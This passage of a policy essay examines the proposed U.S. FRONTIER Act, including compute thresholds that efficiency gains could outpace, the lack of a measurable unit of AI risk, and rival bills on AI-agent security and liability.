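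The technology is also changing faster than the pollutants that earlier laws controlled. A ton of sulphur dioxide does the same damage however a plant produces it, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount they need halves each year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. That is half the threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the model's developer could escape the law. The act lets officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

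The bill is more flexible about outside verifiers. They would propose their own tests, explain how these would keep up with the technology, and lose their licences if the tests became obsolete. The official who approves the tests would therefore have considerable influence over how strict the law was. A later administration could weaken the tests without asking Congress.

### No agreed unit of risk

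Legislators in 1990 could count how many tons of sulphur dioxide a concession added, but AI risk has no similar unit. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. Computing power is easy to count, but it measures what goes into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. A charge based on computing power would be the same for two training runs of the same size, even if only one produced a model that could help build a weapon.

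Without a unit for catastrophic risk, negotiators cannot trade allowances for it, and the public cannot easily tell how much a compromise weakens a bill. Cost-benefit analysis is also harder. For example, a rule that costs $200 million a year would be worth it if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 1 in 5,000, but nobody can currently measure a change that small. The EPA faced a milder version of this problem with its mercury rule, because it could measure the mercury.

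Near-term security gains could make up for some of this uncertainty. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Better containment would protect other companies from break-ins now and could help control more dangerous models later. Officials could estimate the first benefit from the cost of past attacks. Companies that expect to be targets would also have a reason to lobby for the rule, unlike the scattered public that would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe.

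Incident reporting has the same advantage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. A report of stolen model weights, for example, could help other developers defend themselves even if nobody misused the weights. The emergency power offers less in ordinary years, because the government would use it only when a catastrophe seemed imminent.

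Congress could also get many of the security gains without the catastrophic-risk duties. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's own CLAIM Act, that would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. A third, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct the government's standards agency to write security standards for organisations that use agents. If these bills passed first, companies worried about break-ins would have less reason to support the FRONTIER Act.
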